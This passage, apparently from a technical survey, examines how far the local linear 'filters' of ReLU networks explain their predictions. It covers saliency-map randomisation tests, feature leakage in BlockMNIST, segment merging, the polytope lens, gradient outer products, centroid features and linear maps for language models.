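In ordinary networks, however, the part that all the class filters share may be small. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients of the last layer's weight vectors sum to zero over the classes, because the predicted probabilities and the labels both sum to one. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of these weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. The average class filter is that average weight vector multiplied by the slope matrix of the earlier layers, so it tends to shrink too.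 Each filter is then close to its difference from the average filter, which does affect the predictions.

### What one can still conclude from a filter

In a regression network, moving the input by v within a segment changes the output by f·v. In a classifier, the same move changes the log ratio of two class probabilities by (f₁ − f₂)·v. Both formulas hold for every such v, but the change reflects the training data only if the data vary in the direction of v. In other directions, it may reflect the initial weights or deliberate manipulation.

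The weights also support a weak conclusion about where the signal is. If the output follows the signal, at least one input with a nonzero weight must contain the signal. Haufe and colleagues note that nothing more can be concluded from the two nonzero weights in their example. For a classifier, the same reasoning applies to the difference between two filters.

The size or sign of a single weight doesn't show whether its input contains the signal, because that also depends on how the inputs are correlated. With the filter (1, −1), if x₂ contains only the distractor, it is unrelated to the output. If x₁ and x₂ were instead uncorrelated with equal variance, x₂ would be as closely related to the output as x₁.

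## Do the filters show what the network relies on?

A filter gives the exact effect of any change to the input that stays inside the segment. People reading a saliency map usually want to know which parts of the input led to the prediction, which is a different question. A filter helps answer it only if the segment extends far enough from the input and the filter's large weights fall on parts of the input that matter.

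### How far a filter reaches

The distance from an input to the nearest border shrinks as a network grows, because every unit adds borders. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* measured this distance at 10,000 random points for several networks trained on MNIST. With N hidden units, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. It rose quickly at first and then fell slowly, a pattern that *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) also reports.

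In the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, the median radius was 0.0006 and the largest across all 10,000 test images was 0.0091. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by one grey level out of 255 moves the image by 0.0039, so even a change nobody could see may move the image out of its segment.

Leaving the segment matters little if the next filter is almost the same. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, calculated how similar the gradients at two inputs are in a network with random weights. The gradient is a sum over the paths from input to output whose units are all on. For two typical inputs, half of the units in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, so each layer halves the share of the first input's paths that are also on for the second. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ,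 or about 0.001 for ten layers.

Skip connections slow this decay because a path can bypass a layer. The correlation is then (¾)ᴸ, or about 0.06 for ten layers. Adding batch normalisation slows the decay further, making the correlation proportional to 1/√L.

Balduzzi and colleagues plotted the gradients of single-input networks at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which even neighbouring values are unrelated. Their calculation does not cover trained networks, where they expect less of this shattering.

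In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) measured how training changes the borders between two examples. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to tell malignant from benign breast tumours, using 30 measurements per tumour. Then they counted how often a unit switched along the straight line between two held-out cases.

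| Line between | Change in switches during training |
|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | −24.1% |
| Two benign cases | −22.5% |
| A malignant and a benign case | +18.6% |
| Two random points | −4.3% |

After training, filters therefore carry over somewhat better between cases with the same diagnosis. But a line between two malignant cases still crossed roughly 35 borders, down from about 46 before training. In almost every measurement, each crossing changed the slope of the output. The experiment used one small dataset, and nobody knows whether the percentages are similar for images.

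### Randomisation tests

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turns this into two tests. The first replaces trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down to the input or in one layer while the others keep their trained weights. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. Both tests compare the new maps with the original ones.

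They applied the tests to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and to small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The filter | Map changed |
| GradCAM | A coarse map from the last convolutional layer | Map changed |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | The filter, or an average of filters, times the input | Signs changed, but the picture looked similar |
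| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | The gradient with negative values removed at every ReLU, alone or multiplied by GradCAM | Map barely changed when weights were randomised |

Gradient × input maps kept their appearance when layers were randomized because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, and an image of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks like a bird. The rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but only when the signs of the values were included. A viewer who ignored the signs could have mistaken the randomized network's maps for real explanations.

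The plain gradient's pass shows only that the filter depends on the weights, which already follows from the formula for A[x]. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so new weights give a new gradient. A filter of a deep network is a product of weight matrices, and replacing one of them almost always changes the product.

Their analysis of a tiny network is more useful for reading filters. The network applies one 3 × 3 kernel to an image, followed by ReLU, and adds up the results. Each pixel feeds nine units, and its gradient is the sum of the kernel weights that connect it to the units that are on. In a uniform area, all nine units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, their states differ and the gradient changes. A random kernel can therefore produce a filter that outlines the objects in the image, so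 a cat's outline in a trained classifier's filter is not alone evidence that the network has learned anything about cats.

### The dispute over the tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so trained and random networks both respond to the digit, and a correct map of either one highlights it. The two maps can therefore be similar even if the method works perfectly.

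They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the right object for each network. It also highlighted the right photograph in pairs where only one determined the label. Plain gradients did equally well. The evidence consists of example images, but they are enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

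Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. One concerns the structural similarity index, a common measure of similarity that depends on the covariance between matching patches of two maps. Unrelated noise has covariance zero, so a method that returns pure noise gets an almost perfect score on the randomization check. Shattered gradients resemble noise, which may partly explain why the plain gradient does so well.

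The other concerns the order of randomisation. If the output of the lower layers doesn't depend on a pixel, the network's output can't depend on it either, whether the upper layers are trained or random. A faithful map must therefore leave that pixel dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In networks with skip connections, randomising one layer may leave the class scores largely unchanged, in which case the map should stay similar too.

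Binder and colleagues also compared the methods with an occlusion test. The test replaces parts of the image with a blurred copy, starting with the parts the map marks as important, and records how the prediction changes. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output back through the layers, clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP. The test also blurs whole patches, a change far larger than a typical segment, so a filter could score badly and still describe exactly how the network responds to small changes.

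Researchers still use the randomisation tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* lists both among the ways to evaluate a method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't support this conclusion, because a map of pure noise would also have passed. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, cite Adebayo and colleagues for the claim that current gradient-based maps are essentially the same for trained and untrained networks. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, this was true of guided backpropagation but not of the plain gradient.

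### Images with a known answer

A better test needs images in which the researcher knows what the network uses. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces such a dataset, BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square with lines through it and is unrelated to the class.

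Shah and colleagues trained ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered slightly to cause as much error as possible. Both kinds reached 99.99% test accuracy. Setting every pixel of the null block to zero changed almost no predictions, so the networks relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

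Shah and colleagues propose *feature leakage* as the explanation, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit.

A simplified dataset shows how leakage arises. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and its sign is the class. All the others are zero. Adding up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and the filter of this sum is

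(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

for every input, wherever the signal is. Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has an optimal solution of this kind, with equally large gradients at all five positions. Here "optimal" means that it separates the classes by the largest margin, which is where gradient descent ends up if it converges. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

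The filter is correct, because raising any of the five numbers would raise the sum, just as drawing a digit in the null block could change the network's prediction. Shah and colleagues accept that this is natural in hindsight, but warn that a viewer who sees a bright null block will think the block matters.

In the simplified dataset, multiplying the filter by the input removes the leakage, because only the signal is nonzero. In BlockMNIST, the lines in the null block are nonzero too, so leakage onto them remains. For ordinary networks, Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and occluding small patches all marked the null block.

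Multiplying the weights by the input can still help with photographs. Druc and colleagues found that maps of the weights alone exaggerated the importance of the background in ImageNet photographs, because the background's contributions cancelled within each pixel. For example, weights of 1, −½ and −½ for red, green and blue are all nonzero, but their contributions add up to zero on a grey pixel, where the three colour values are equal.

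### Masking and retraining

Nobody knows which pixels in an ordinary photograph are informative, so Shah and colleagues used an indirect test called DiffROAR. It ranks the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient, then trains one new network on images that keep only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom-ranked ones. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

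In the tests on simple fully connected networks, the first network was more accurate on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but on Fashion-MNIST the gradient ranking was no better than a random one. For residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the *smallest* gradients were more useful for classification when the images kept less than about 40% of their pixels.

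Adversarial training made the difference positive on all four datasets. With 20% of the pixels, it raised the score of three other convolutional architectures from between −5 and 2 percentage points to about 15.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR's main limitation is its assumption that the new networks learn the same features as the original. A new network might also use the shape of the mask as a clue to the class. The test ranks pixels mainly by the size of a weight, regardless of its sign or the pixel's value. Size alone is a poor guide, as expected from the examples of distractors and of terms shared by all class scores. Leftover initial weights seem to be a minor factor in these networks, because the gradients were at least ten times larger after training than before and uncorrelated with their earlier values.

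### Making the filters more readable

**Adversarial training** produces a different network. In the simplified dataset, suppose an attacker may change every number by up to 0.35. The attacker can then change the sum of the first five by 1.75, which is more than enough to reverse its sign. A robust network has to ignore small values, for example by computing

ReLU(xᵢ − ½) − ReLU(−xᵢ − ½)

for each of the five positions and adding the results. A signal of 1 is still at least 0.65 after the attack and gets through, while the other numbers stay below ½ and have no effect. The gradient is now nonzero only at the position of the signal. This is also what Shah and colleagues found when they trained a network against such attacks.

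The new filter is easier to read because the adversarially trained network no longer responds to faint signals elsewhere. The ordinary network does respond to them, so the new filter doesn't show how that network works. On the four image datasets, the adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on unaltered images.

**Averaging over a neighbourhood** leaves the network unchanged. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many randomly perturbed copies of an input x. This average approximates the gradient of a blurred function, whose value at x is the network's average output over all possible noisy copies of x. The averaging largely cancels the noise from shattering and leaves the slope that the filters around x have in common.

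The average may match none of these filters. In the network worked by hand, the filter is (2, 2) on one side of the point (1, 1) and (−2, 6) on the other, so the output falls whether x₁ rises or drops from that point. With a little noise around the point, the average is (0, 4), which wrongly suggests that x₁ has no effect.

Averaging doesn't remove leakage either. SmoothGrad highlighted the null block at all three noise levels that Shah and colleagues tried. Walker and colleagues instead average the centroids around an input. Their examples show clear outlines of objects, and the outlines are clearer for an adversarially trained network. They also found that the averaged maps of untrained networks were uninformative. They made these comparisons by eye and didn't test whether the highlighted parts matter to the prediction.

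**Enlarging the segments** also changes the network. The method of Lee and colleagues pushes borders away from the data by penalising large gradients of the hidden units and any pre-activation between −1 and 1. On MNIST, it raised the median radius to 0.03, about 50 times its original value, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The 10,000 test images then had 8,523 different local maps, and some segments contained images of both 1s and 7s.

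The benefit was much smaller for an 18-layer residual network trained on photographs. Computing the radii would have taken too long, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed when they altered the image slightly. Their training reduced the median change by about 6%. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) enlarges segments to help prove that small changes to an input won't alter the prediction, since the distance to the decision boundary is easy to calculate inside a segment. Both methods make a filter hold over a larger area, but a stable filter can still highlight the wrong block.

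### Networks designed to align with their input

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele designed networks whose weights have to resemble the input, instead of repairing the filters of ordinary networks. Their CoDA networks (2021) calculate a new weight vector w(x) for every input, with length at most 1. So the output w(x)·x can't exceed ‖x‖, and reaches it only if w(x) points in the same direction as x. Training the network to give high scores to the right class therefore pulls the weights towards patterns in the input.

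Their B-cos networks (2022) achieve this with fixed weights. A unit has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes

|cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ · (w·x),

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2, an input at 60 degrees to w gives a quarter of the largest possible output instead of half. A unit must align closely with its input to produce a large output.

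If we treat the factor |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ as part of the weights, multiplying the weights of all layers gives a matrix W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)x, with no offset. But for B greater than 1, W(x) changes continuously with x and is not the gradient. For example, one unit with w = (1, 0), B = 2 and the input (3, 4) has an output of 1.8. Its input-dependent weights are (0.6, 0), whereas its gradient is (0.98, −0.29). Multiplying each weight by its input gives that input's contribution to the output, while the gradient gives the effect of a small change in the input. In a ReLU network without biases, the same filter gives both the contributions and the gradient.

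Alignment also makes it harder to cancel a distractor. For the earlier inputs x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, with s = 1, a linear unit with weights proportional to (1, −1) gives 0.71 for any d. With B = 2, the unit gives 0.5 when d = 0 but only 0.14 when d = 2, because a strong distractor increases the angle between the input and the weights. Several units together may be able to correct this, but the design still favours filters that look like the input, and the best filter for a signal may look quite different.

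## Can the filters of many segments be combined into features?

A filter describes one segment, and in a large network almost every input may have its own segment. To describe a network as a whole, researchers have merged similar segments, grouped them by meaning, averaged their filters and looked for common directions among their centroids.

### Merging similar segments

In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) studied small networks trained on tabular data, partly because banks have to explain their credit models. Like OpenBox, their method computes the filter and offset of every segment that contains training examples. One network, with four hidden layers of 40 units, had 7,423 such segments for about 7,900 credit records. Of these segments, 98.2% contained only one record or only records with the same outcome.

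Their algorithm therefore merges segments. It averages the training examples in each segment, and two segments can merge only if their averages are close. Among such neighbours, it merges those with the most similar filters and offsets. It then merges very small groups into a larger neighbour and fits a new linear model to the data in each group.

| Task | Occupied segments | Linear models after merging | Network's test score | Merged model's test score |
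|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wave of changing frequency (error) | 64 | 10.3 | 0.0486 | 0.0721 |
| Two concentric circles (AUC) | 530 | 9.4 | 0.917 | 0.872 |
| Boston house prices (error) | 155 | 4.0 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 |
| Credit records (AUC) | 7,423 | 1.6 | 0.800 | 0.805 |

The segment counts come from one network per task, and the other numbers are averages over 100 runs. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The wave and the circles needed about ten linear models and still lost accuracy. One or two were enough for the credit records, even though the network had thousands of segments.

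Sudjianto and colleagues also tested more directly how well a filter works outside its own segment, by applying single filters from a network to the whole training set. The offset does not affect the result, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In a network that predicts defaults on home loans, the filter of the largest segment reached an AUC of 0.834 on all the training loans, compared with 0.848 for the full network. For the circles, the filters of the five largest segments had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.92 inside their own segments but about 0.50 on all the data, because a filter that points outwards on one side of a circle points inwards on the other.

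The home-loan network had ten hidden units and 62 occupied segments, which the algorithm merged into three groups. In the largest group, with 85% of the loans, the prediction depended mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. In another group, where 90% of borrowers defaulted, the most important input was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. The test AUC rose slightly, from 0.832 to 0.839.

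The weak point is the last step, where the algorithm fits the new models to the recorded outcomes, so their weights are no longer the network's filters. A merged model that outperforms the network may be a better model of the loans, but its predictions must differ from those of the network it is supposed to explain.

*Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* (2021) also uses the network's own grouping of its inputs, and measures how important each input feature is within each group.

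### REALM

In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) merge segments by activation pattern. They first train a second network, with one wide hidden layer, to imitate the original, because deep networks have too many patterns to cluster reliably. They then cluster the on and off states of this layer into between 10 and 150 groups, called regimes, and fit a linear model in each. A separate linear classifier, the explanatory gate, learns to predict an input's regime and so shows which input variables determine it.

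| | Bike rentals (error) | California house prices (error) | Forest cover type (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| Imitating network | 90.4 | 0.525 | 0.991 |
| REALM (50, 150 and 30 regimes) | 142.3 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
| One linear model | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |

The imitating network was almost as accurate as the original, so nearly all the loss in accuracy came from replacing its segments with regimes. REALM closed between 45% and 70% of the gap between a single linear model and the original network. More regimes helped for house prices and forest cover, but the error for bike rentals was lowest with only ten regimes.

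The regimes also show why one global weight per input can mislead. In the house-price model, house age had a weight of 0.74 in one regime and −0.33 in another. But the explanatory gate was often poor at predicting which of the 150 regimes applied (AUC 0.74), so it may remain unclear why one weight applies rather than the other.

For images, the linear models use features from a convolutional layer instead of pixels. The ten regimes for MNIST separated handwriting styles, such as slanted and upright 1s. On CIFAR-10, some regimes grouped dogs by pose and trucks by the direction they faced. Activation patterns can therefore group images by properties that aren't in the labels.

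REALM compares two patterns by counting the units that differ, giving extra weight to units that are on. It doesn't account for how strongly each unit affects the output, so two similar patterns can still have very different filters. REALM's linear models are fitted to data, like the merged models of Sudjianto and colleagues, and its regimes come from the imitating network, which may divide the inputs differently from the original.

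### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) applied the partition to hidden layers of larger networks. Interpretability researchers often describe a hidden layer by its individual units or by directions, which are weighted combinations of units. Many units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. The problem with directions is that multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same number keeps their direction but can change the predicted class, for example from cougar to cheetah.

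Black and colleagues proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring segments with similar affine maps. Their segments divide a layer's activation space, and each corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive units in the following layers. The researchers tested three predictions.

The first was that small groups of segments have a single meaning. They clustered activations from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2, as well as GPT-2's activation patterns. Most clusters seemed to have one meaning, such as strings of DNA or terms for patients in medical trials. But directions found with a standard factorisation method also mostly had one meaning across many segments, which weakens the case for replacing directions.

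The second was that borders are denser between different classes than within one. In InceptionV1, they divided the number of units whose state differed between two images by the distance between the images' activations. This density was slightly higher for pairs of images from different classes, and the difference grew in later layers. An untrained network didn't show this difference. The result resembles Özkan and Hirsch's finding for tumours, but the effect is small.

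The third was that scaling an activation vector changes the predicted class where borders are dense. This mostly failed. Borders were densest about halfway between the activation and zero, but many class changes happened at large scales, where borders were sparse. The predicted class can change without the vector crossing any border, because within a segment the class scores for a scaled activation th are tAh + b, which are straight lines in t. For example, two scores of 2t and t + 3 cross at t = 3, where the higher-scoring of the two classes changes.

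Black and colleagues say they are unsure whether the benefits of this approach outweigh its drawbacks. Clustering assigns each input to a single group, so it can't describe an image as a combination of, say, fur, a tail and grass. GPT-2 also uses a smooth activation function, so its neurons are only approximately "on" or "off".

### Averaging products of gradients

Averaging filters directly can hide an input that matters, as when (−2, 6) and (2, 2) averaged to (0, 4) in the network worked by hand. Squares don't cancel. For a network with one output, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, therefore multiply each filter g by itself to form the matrix ggᵀ, and average these matrices over the data. The result is the *average gradient outer product*. For the two filters above, it is

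½ [[4, −12], [−12, 36]] + ½ [[4, 4], [4, 4]] = [[4, −4], [−4, 20]],

where the inner brackets are rows. The diagonal contains the average squared weight of each input, here 4 and 20, so x₁ now counts. The other entries show which weights tend to have the same or opposite signs. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the output is most sensitive over the whole dataset.

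Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that in a trained network this matrix is proportional to W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ contains the weights of the first layer. They conjecture the same for later layers, using gradients with respect to each layer's input. If so, training strengthens the input directions that most affect the output.

Across 121 classification tasks on tabular data, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. The first layer started near zero in these tests, which largely removes the leftover initial weights. In four tasks on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the correlation for the first layer was between 0.97 and 0.998.

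Some of this agreement follows from the chain rule. Every filter equals W₁ᵀv, where v is the gradient with respect to the first layer's pre-activations. The average gradient outer product is therefore W₁ᵀVW₁, where V is the average of vvᵀ. The conjecture holds exactly if V is a multiple of the identity matrix, but V need not have that form. In the network worked by hand, W₁ᵀW₁ is [[2, 0], [0, 2]], which weights both inputs equally, unlike the matrix above.

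The proofs cover only special cases. One assumes a single training example x and a first layer that starts at zero. Every update to a row of W₁ is then a multiple of x, so both matrices are multiples of xxᵀ. Another assumes very wide later layers with random weights but allows any first layer, so it can't show how training determines the first layer. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a competing theorem about how networks learn features.

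The matrix can still show what a network uses. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in CelebA photographs with 90.8% accuracy, and found that the largest diagonal entries were around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7%, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2%. This replacement test is stronger evidence than a saliency map alone because it changes the image enough to move it well outside the segment of any one filter.

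They also trained new networks on only the 2% of pixel values with the largest diagonal entries of W₁ᵀW₁, and accuracy improved in many of the CelebA tasks. In the DiffROAR test, by contrast, ranking pixels separately for each image was often no better than chance. A single ranking for all images suits photographs in which eyes and lips are always in roughly the same place, but it would not work for BlockMNIST, where the digit can be in either half of the image.

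Another test used the matrix in a kernel machine, a model that predicts from the distances between an input and the training examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues fitted a kernel machine, computed its average gradient outer product, used this matrix to redefine distance, and repeated the process. Average accuracy on the 121 tasks was 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for a standard kernel machine and 79.4% for an ordinary neural network. The matrix therefore contains information that helps prediction even outside neural networks.

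But it doesn't solve the distractor problem. The filter (1, −1), which cancels a distractor, gives the matrix [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], whose diagonal makes both inputs look equally important. The matrix also ignores offsets.

### Centroids as features

Many interpretability methods treat features as directions in a hidden layer's activation space. Walker and colleagues object that a network may compute a property in one layer and never use it afterwards. Under their Linear Centroids Hypothesis, features are instead directions among centroids. A centroid is the sum of the rows of a slope matrix, which here is often the matrix for just one part of the network, so the centroid depends on what that part does with its input.

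They support this with a lemma about ReLU networks. It states that a network can represent two sets of inputs as distinct features only if their activations form separate linear directions in some layer. The lemma also states that this separation is not sufficient, which is correct because a later layer can multiply the activations by zero.

The proof of the first claim has a gap because it assumes that the two sets have different activation patterns and that some unit is on for only one of them. A single segment can separate two classes, as the large one for coats and pullovers did. Even when the patterns differ, there may be no single unit that separates the sets. For example, the function f from the first section is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1 and x = 2, but none of its three units separates x = 1 from the other two points. The conclusion often still holds for a simpler reason, which is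 that each output is an affine function of the last hidden layer. If a threshold on the output separates two sets, a hyperplane therefore separates their activations in that layer.

The gap affects the hypothesis itself, because centroids can't show a difference that the network detects within one segment, where all inputs have the same centroid. For example, a network without ReLUs has only one centroid, however many properties of the input it uses.

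Summing the rows can also lose information. If two classes have the filters (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the centroid is (0, 0), although x₁ determines the prediction. In general, the centroid at a classifier's output is the number of classes times the average class filter, which has no effect on the softmax output. Centroids may still be informative in trained networks, but this is not guaranteed.

Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the radii, which contain the offsets. Two segments with the same filters but different offsets therefore look identical.

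### Tests of the centroid hypothesis

In one test, a network learned to tell whether a point lies inside a star. The centroids for points along the star's edges fell on straight lines. In a single layer, the border between two neighbouring segments is perpendicular to the difference between their centroids, so the borders between centroids on a line are parallel. Many parallel borders along an edge let the network change its output quickly there.

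Walker and colleagues coloured Fashion-MNIST clothing images with ten colours and varied how closely the colour matched the class. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the colour from either the activations or the centroids of the part of the network that produces the class scores. The probes could read the colour from the activations even when it was random, but from the centroids only to the extent that it was related to the class.

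This suggests that the centroids leave out colour when the network doesn't need it. It is weaker evidence that they represent colour when the network uses it, because if each class has its own colour, a probe that can read only the class will also predict the colour.

**Dictionaries from DINOv2 and DINOv3.** A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. Walker and colleagues trained these autoencoders on activations and on centroids from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The centroid dictionary led to more accurate classification of new images than the activation dictionary did, and more of its entries were active on those images.

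They also compared the dictionaries of DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. Most centroid entries had a close match in the other model, while many activation entries had a best cosine similarity of only about 0.4. These results are hard to interpret because separately trained networks have no common order for their hidden units, so even the same feature could have a different direction in each. The close centroid matches could also arise if all the centroids share a large common component.

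Clement and Joseph had earlier found a unit in GPT-2 Large that helps predict the word "an". Walker and colleagues used a prompt about picking an apple and ranked the units in that layer by how much the centroid changed when each one was disturbed. The known unit ranked in the top 0.2%, or about the top ten of the layer's 5,120 units, so the method narrows the search but doesn't identify the unit. The test covered one unit and one prompt.

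Walker and colleagues built probes for Llama-3.1-8B from the difference between the average vectors for likely and unlikely text, then used them to tell true statements from false ones. The probes based on centroids worked better than those based on activations. They conclude that centroids capture the action of producing a truthful statement. A simpler explanation is that true statements tend to be more likely, and that centroid probes detect likelihood more reliably than activation probes do.

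Computing centroids can take much longer than extracting activations. Walker and colleagues put the extra time at 10 to 15%, which fits the DINO experiment (8.7 seconds for centroids, 7.8 for activations). But for Llama, centroids took 2,329 seconds and activations took 470.

### Transformers and smooth activations

Most language models are transformers with smooth activation functions, so their slopes change continuously and they have no segments over which the gradient gives an exact affine map. The gradient still describes the effect of a small change in the input, and many tools that use only gradients still work. When Walker and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in the star network with a smooth function, the centroids hardly changed.

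Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, nevertheless constructs a linear map that reproduces a language model's output almost exactly for one input. Many nonlinear functions are the input multiplied by a factor that depends on the input, and the method freezes that factor at its value for the chosen input. For example, the activation function Swish is x·s(x), where s(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 2, s is 0.88 and Swish is 1.76. Freezing s gives the linear function 0.88x, which matches Swish's value at x = 2 but not its slope there, which is 1.09.

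Golden applies the same idea to the other nonlinear parts of a transformer. Attention gives each position in the text a weighted sum of information from other positions, and the method freezes the weights. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, and the method freezes the divisor. Since these models mostly have no biases, the frozen model is a matrix product without an offset. For Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, its error was about one millionth of the size of the output in standard numerical precision.

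The matrices depend on only a few directions. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of the strongest directions corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". In early layers, the words were unintelligible. Golden also used a matrix from a text about the Golden Gate to steer other outputs. With this steering, a Qwen model asked to continue "Here is a painting of the" described the Golden Gate Bridge. These were pilot results with one example for each of three models.

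The near-exact match is weaker evidence than it seems, because many matrices map a given vector x to a given output y, including yxᵀ/‖x‖², which works exactly for any model. A ReLU filter is more informative because it also gives the output for every other input in its segment. Golden's matrix is valid only at the original input, and because it freezes the attention weights, it omits how a word changes which other words the model attends to. As in B-cos networks, the matrix shows contributions to the output rather than the gradient.

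The Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, averages a language model's slope matrices over tokens (words or word pieces) and uses the result to translate hidden activations into words. But *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the matrices being averaged. For example, quarter turns to the left and right both preserve the length of every vector, but their average is the zero matrix.

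### Sparse autoencoders as splines

Spline theory also applies to the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to study transformers. A TopK autoencoder computes wᵢ·x + bᵢ for every dictionary entry i, keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. It is an affine map as long as it keeps the same K entries, so it has exact segments even if its input x is an activation vector from a transformer that has none.

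*SplInterp* (2025) proves that these segments form a Kth-order power diagram, which groups inputs by their K nearest centres instead of the single nearest one. By the same identity as for a ReLU layer, the entries with the K largest values are the K with the smallest squared distance minus radius. A dictionary of four entries with K = 2 can have six segments, one for each pair of entries. As in a ReLU layer, the segments share weight vectors, so training can't move them independently.

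These segments belong to the autoencoder, so they don't show where the transformer itself changes its behaviour, but they do relate sparse dictionaries to the polytope lens. With K = 1, the autoencoder assigns each input to one group, much as the clusters of Black and colleagues do. With a larger K, several dictionary entries can combine to describe the same input, which those clusters could not express.
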